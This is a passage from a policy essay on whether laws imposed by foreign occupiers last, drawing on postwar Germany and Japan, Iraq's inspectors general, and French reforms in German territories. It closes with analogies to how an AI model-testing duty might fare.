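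The German case is the clearest in which legislators dropped an occupier's text and kept its purpose, so it offers some support for rebuilding a foreign rule in domestic form. The support is limited because the Freiburg school wanted the same thing independently of the occupiers. German legislators might have passed a similar law without an occupation, though probably later and against better-organised cartels. Haley also finds that the German and Japanese laws converged to an unexpected degree over the next 50 years. If so, whether a country wrote its own text, as Germany did, or amended a foreign one, as Japan did, mattered less in the long run than one might think.

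### Iraq's inspectors general

In February 2004 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed Iraq after the invasion, issued Order 57. It put an inspector general in every ministry, modelled on those in American government. The inspectors would audit their ministries, investigate complaints and pass evidence of corruption to a new Integrity Commission and the courts. They could compel people to give evidence. Paul Bremer, the Authority's head, appointed the first 29 in June, just before he left the country. Musings on Iraq (2012), a blog on Iraqi politics, reports that the inspectors caused immediate resentment and that politicians fought hard over who would control them.

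The main design flaw was that each inspector belonged to the ministry he or she was supposed to investigate. The Bayan Center's *Practical Mechanisms to Combat Corruption in Iraq* (2019) explains that the minister controlled the office's staff and could transfer them in and out. It proposed moving the inspectors under the prime minister, which would have freed them from the ministers but perhaps only by putting them under someone more powerful. In late 2008 the government of Nouri al-Maliki, then prime minister, was already dismissing inspectors without announcing it, according to Ankawa's *Maliki government dismissing oversight officials*, a reposted press report. Iraqi officials disagreed about how many of the 30 or so ministries had received dismissal orders.

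Members of parliament tried to abolish the offices from 2015, according to an article opposing abolition on the commentary site 1001 Iraqi Thoughts. On 9 March 2019 they approved abolition in a first, non-binding vote. Al-Monitor's *Will Iraq close all inspectors general offices?* (2019) reports that some people feared the vote would allow more corruption. The binding law followed that October. Amwaj.media reports that some legislators considered the offices unconstitutional because inspectors held the rank of deputy minister, and parliament had to approve appointments at that rank. President Barham Saleh gave administrative friction and the offices' futility among his reasons for ratifying the law.

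None of these reasons concerns the offices' American origin. Legislators may have objected to it without saying so, since the offices' ineffectiveness already made them easy to attack. The timing doesn't suggest a rejection of the occupier either, because the offices outlasted the formal occupation by 15 years and the American withdrawal of 2011 by almost eight.

The occupiers who created the inspectors also created the Integrity Commission to fight the same corruption, but the Commission survived and took over the inspectors' files. Iraq's 2005 constitution names it as an independent body, so legislators couldn't have removed it with an ordinary law, though this protection didn't necessarily make it effective.

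### How long occupation constitutions last

Single cases can mislead, so Elkins and colleagues also compiled a list of foreign occupations of independent states since 1816. They found 107 occupations. The occupied states adopted 42 new constitutions during an occupation or within three years of its end. The expected lifespan of these constitutions was about 13 years, compared with about 17 for all constitutions. Of those that outlasted the occupation, roughly half disappeared within two years of its end.

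The essay starts from the fact that nobody outside a country can normally enforce its constitution. A constitution lasts if those who lose out under it would rather keep it than risk a new one, and if citizens will act together when leaders break it. An occupier can undermine both conditions. People may not know or respect a text that foreigners helped to write in private, and they have little reason to defend it while foreign soldiers are defending it. Cuba's constitution of 1902, for example, let the United States intervene if democratic government failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise and tried to bring the Americans in on their own side.

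The four-year difference is fairly small, and foreign imposition may not have caused all of it. The comparison doesn't control for other differences between countries, though according to the essay, further work leaves the general pattern much the same. Occupied countries have often just lost a war, and defeat alone makes a new constitution about 50 percent more likely. Some of the constitutions also ended before the occupation did. Afghanistan went through three while Soviet troops were there, so these weren't cases of a country rejecting imposed rules after the occupier left.

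The three-year rule also brings in odd cases. France's 1946 constitution counts as a product of German occupation, although French politicians wrote it after the Germans had left. A Mexican constitution dated 1867, the year Mexican republicans executed the emperor France had installed, also counts as a product of occupation. That constitution lasted 50 years, which raises the group's average lifespan even though no occupier wanted it.

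Occupiers do not usually export their own constitutions either. Elkins and colleagues compared which of 92 rights each constitution contains, using a scale from -1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Pairs of constitutions from the same period scored -0.35 on average, compared with -0.28 for those of an occupied country and its main occupier. Japan's new constitution of 1946 was more similar to its own predecessor than to any of the other 62 then in force, and the American one ranked sixth in similarity. However, this measure covers only rights, so it misses the most important change of 1946, the transfer of sovereignty from the emperor to the people.

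Of 191 constitutions in force, the American one ranked 176th in similarity to Iraq's constitution of 2005. Elkins and colleagues still thought the Iraqi constitution's prospects were poor, partly because it left the division of oil money until after an election that Shia parties were sure to win, which gave Sunnis little reason to support it. It was still in force 20 years later, which is longer than the average constitution lasts. But Iraq went through a civil war and long political crises in that time, so a constitution can last even when much of what its drafters promised doesn't happen.

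### German territories under French rule

Between 1792 and 1815 France took over much of western and northern Germany. It introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law, abolished serfdom and the guilds that controlled entry to trades, and let peasants buy out their feudal obligations. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011), the best-known study of the economic effects of imposed law, examined whether the territories under French rule later grew faster.

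Their sample covers 19 territories, and the main comparison uses the 13 west of the river Elbe. They measured French influence by years of French control. Because there are no good income figures for the period, they measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. By 1900, each year of French rule was associated with an extra 0.63 percentage points of urbanisation, or 12 points for the Rhineland, which France held for 19 years. The effect appeared only in the second half of the nineteenth century, when industry was spreading.

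The estimate is imprecise. The figure for 1900 alone is not statistically significant. The figures for 1850, 1875 and 1900 taken together come very close to the usual threshold for significance when larger territories count for more, but are far from it when each territory counts equally. Acemoglu and colleagues' statement that they found no sign of harm is better supported. In the 2009 working-paper version, also called *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, they argue that the French destroyed the power of elites who opposed economic change. They present this as evidence against the view that foreign institutions can't be transplanted.

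Kopsidis and Bromley (2015) dispute the dates behind this argument in *The French revolution and German industrialization*. Acemoglu and colleagues had built an index of the average number of years four reforms had been in force. Kopsidis and Bromley drop the abolition of serfdom from the index, because they say serfdom had ended in practice before the French came, and correct 31 of the 57 remaining dates.

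| Average years of reform by 1850 | Acemoglu and colleagues | Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Territories under French rule | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Other territories west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Territories east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

With the new dates, most of the gap disappears. Kopsidis and Bromley think coal explains the later growth better. They also doubt that French rule could change how people behaved, because it lasted only three to six years in most of the territories. They say France ruled only 5 percent of Germans for longer than that, but their own population figures give about 14 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues had left out the coal-rich Ruhr as a check and got similar results, although coal mattered outside the Ruhr too.

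A later study by Lecce and Ogliari used data on 447 Prussian counties and suggested that French reforms helped where the local culture resembled France's and did harm where it didn't. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, re-examined the same data. Most counties under French rule lay in western Prussia, which had weaker landlords and more rural industry before the French arrived. Once he accounted for this, he found no benefit from French rule and no effect of culture.

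The economic benefits are therefore in doubt, but the same history shows which reforms survived. Westphalia and Brunswick each spent six years under French rule, by Acemoglu and colleagues' dates. Most of Westphalia then passed to Prussia, which was carrying out similar reforms, and the guilds stayed abolished. In Brunswick the old dynasty returned and restored them. Kopsidis and Bromley think Brunswick abolished its guilds again in 1821, not 1864, which would make the setback much shorter. Even so, after equally long occupations, whether the guilds returned depended on who governed next. In the Rhineland, new local elites who had done well under the French code fought to keep it, and Edwards agrees that it stayed in force there for the rest of the century.

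### Why some imposed rules outlast the occupier

One explanation is that force removes the people who would have blocked a rule. This fits the Rhineland, where the old rulers never regained power, and Brunswick, where they did. It also fits Japan well. The Americans destroyed the army and bought out the landlords, but they governed through the existing ministries and kept most civil servants in their jobs. The constitution and the land reform, which took power from the army, the court and the landlords, lasted. The other four reforms took power from ministries, which won much of it back. In Iraq the Americans removed Saddam Hussein's circle, but the inspectors' opponents were ministers in the governments that followed, so force had not weakened them.

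Imposing a rule by force might also make it less likely to last by marking it as foreign. Elkins and colleagues expect citizens to be less willing to defend a text that is noticeably imported, especially when nationalism is strong after a war. What happened to Japan's police and school boards fits this, as does West Germany's decision to replace the Allied law. But the Japanese constitution is a serious counterexample, since its opponents knew and publicised its origin for decades without managing to change a word. In most of the other cases, the recorded complaints are about cost, complexity or who controls whom. People who resent foreign rule can complain in those terms too, so the evidence doesn't exclude backlash against a law's foreign origin, but it suggests that such backlash seldom decides the outcome on its own.

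Most cases fit the explanation that a rule survives if enough people at home would lose by its repeal and can prevent it. Japanese farmers had votes, the Socialists had a third of parliament, and the Rhineland's new elites had money and influence. Investors and honest Iraqi taxpayers were numerous but scattered, and each had too little at stake to fight for a commission or an inspector. This also explains why force sometimes works. The occupation of Japan gave tenants their landlords' fields, which weakened the reform's opponents and created defenders for it.

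Almost any surviving rule benefits somebody, so this explanation is easy to apply too generously. A fair test would identify the beneficiaries before the occupier leaves and predict the outcome from their numbers, organisation and legal powers. In 1952 an observer could have done this for land reform, and probably for the securities commission. It would have been harder for the competition law, whose main defenders were its own enforcement staff and a few sympathetic officials. They were too weak to stop the 1953 amendments but kept the institution going until politicians wanted it again.

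### No occupier has imposed an AI rule

No occupying power is known to have imposed an AI safety rule, so any lesson for AI has to come from imposed constitutions and from imposed rules on farmland, cartels and corruption. The securities commission and the inspectors general are probably the closest comparisons to a duty to test AI models. Like them, a testing duty would depend on a specialist body that keeps watching powerful organisations, and would protect people who may never know it. Japanese farmers could see the land they had gained, but nobody can point to a disaster that a safety test prevented. If the comparison holds, an imposed testing duty would be fragile unless it also created organised supporters, such as testing firms or companies that want their competitors to follow the same rules.

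An occupation that imposed such a duty is also hard to imagine. The most capable models come mainly from the United States and China, which nobody is likely to occupy. A smaller occupied country would mostly use AI that others had built, so an occupier would more plausibly regulate hiring tools or police software there than the training of large models. The occupier would also have less legal freedom than MacArthur had. The Allies governed Japan and Germany under an old principle that gave the victor almost unlimited authority over a defeated state. Modern law requires occupiers to preserve existing institutions, and many lawyers think the Americans broke that law in Iraq.

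Occupation also differs from the pressure that governments face over AI. A tariff threat or the promise of EU membership may persuade a government to adopt a rule, but the rule's opponents keep their positions in ministries, companies and parliament. The government therefore faces the resentment that force can cause, without the removal of opponents that helped some of the Japanese and Rhineland reforms survive.
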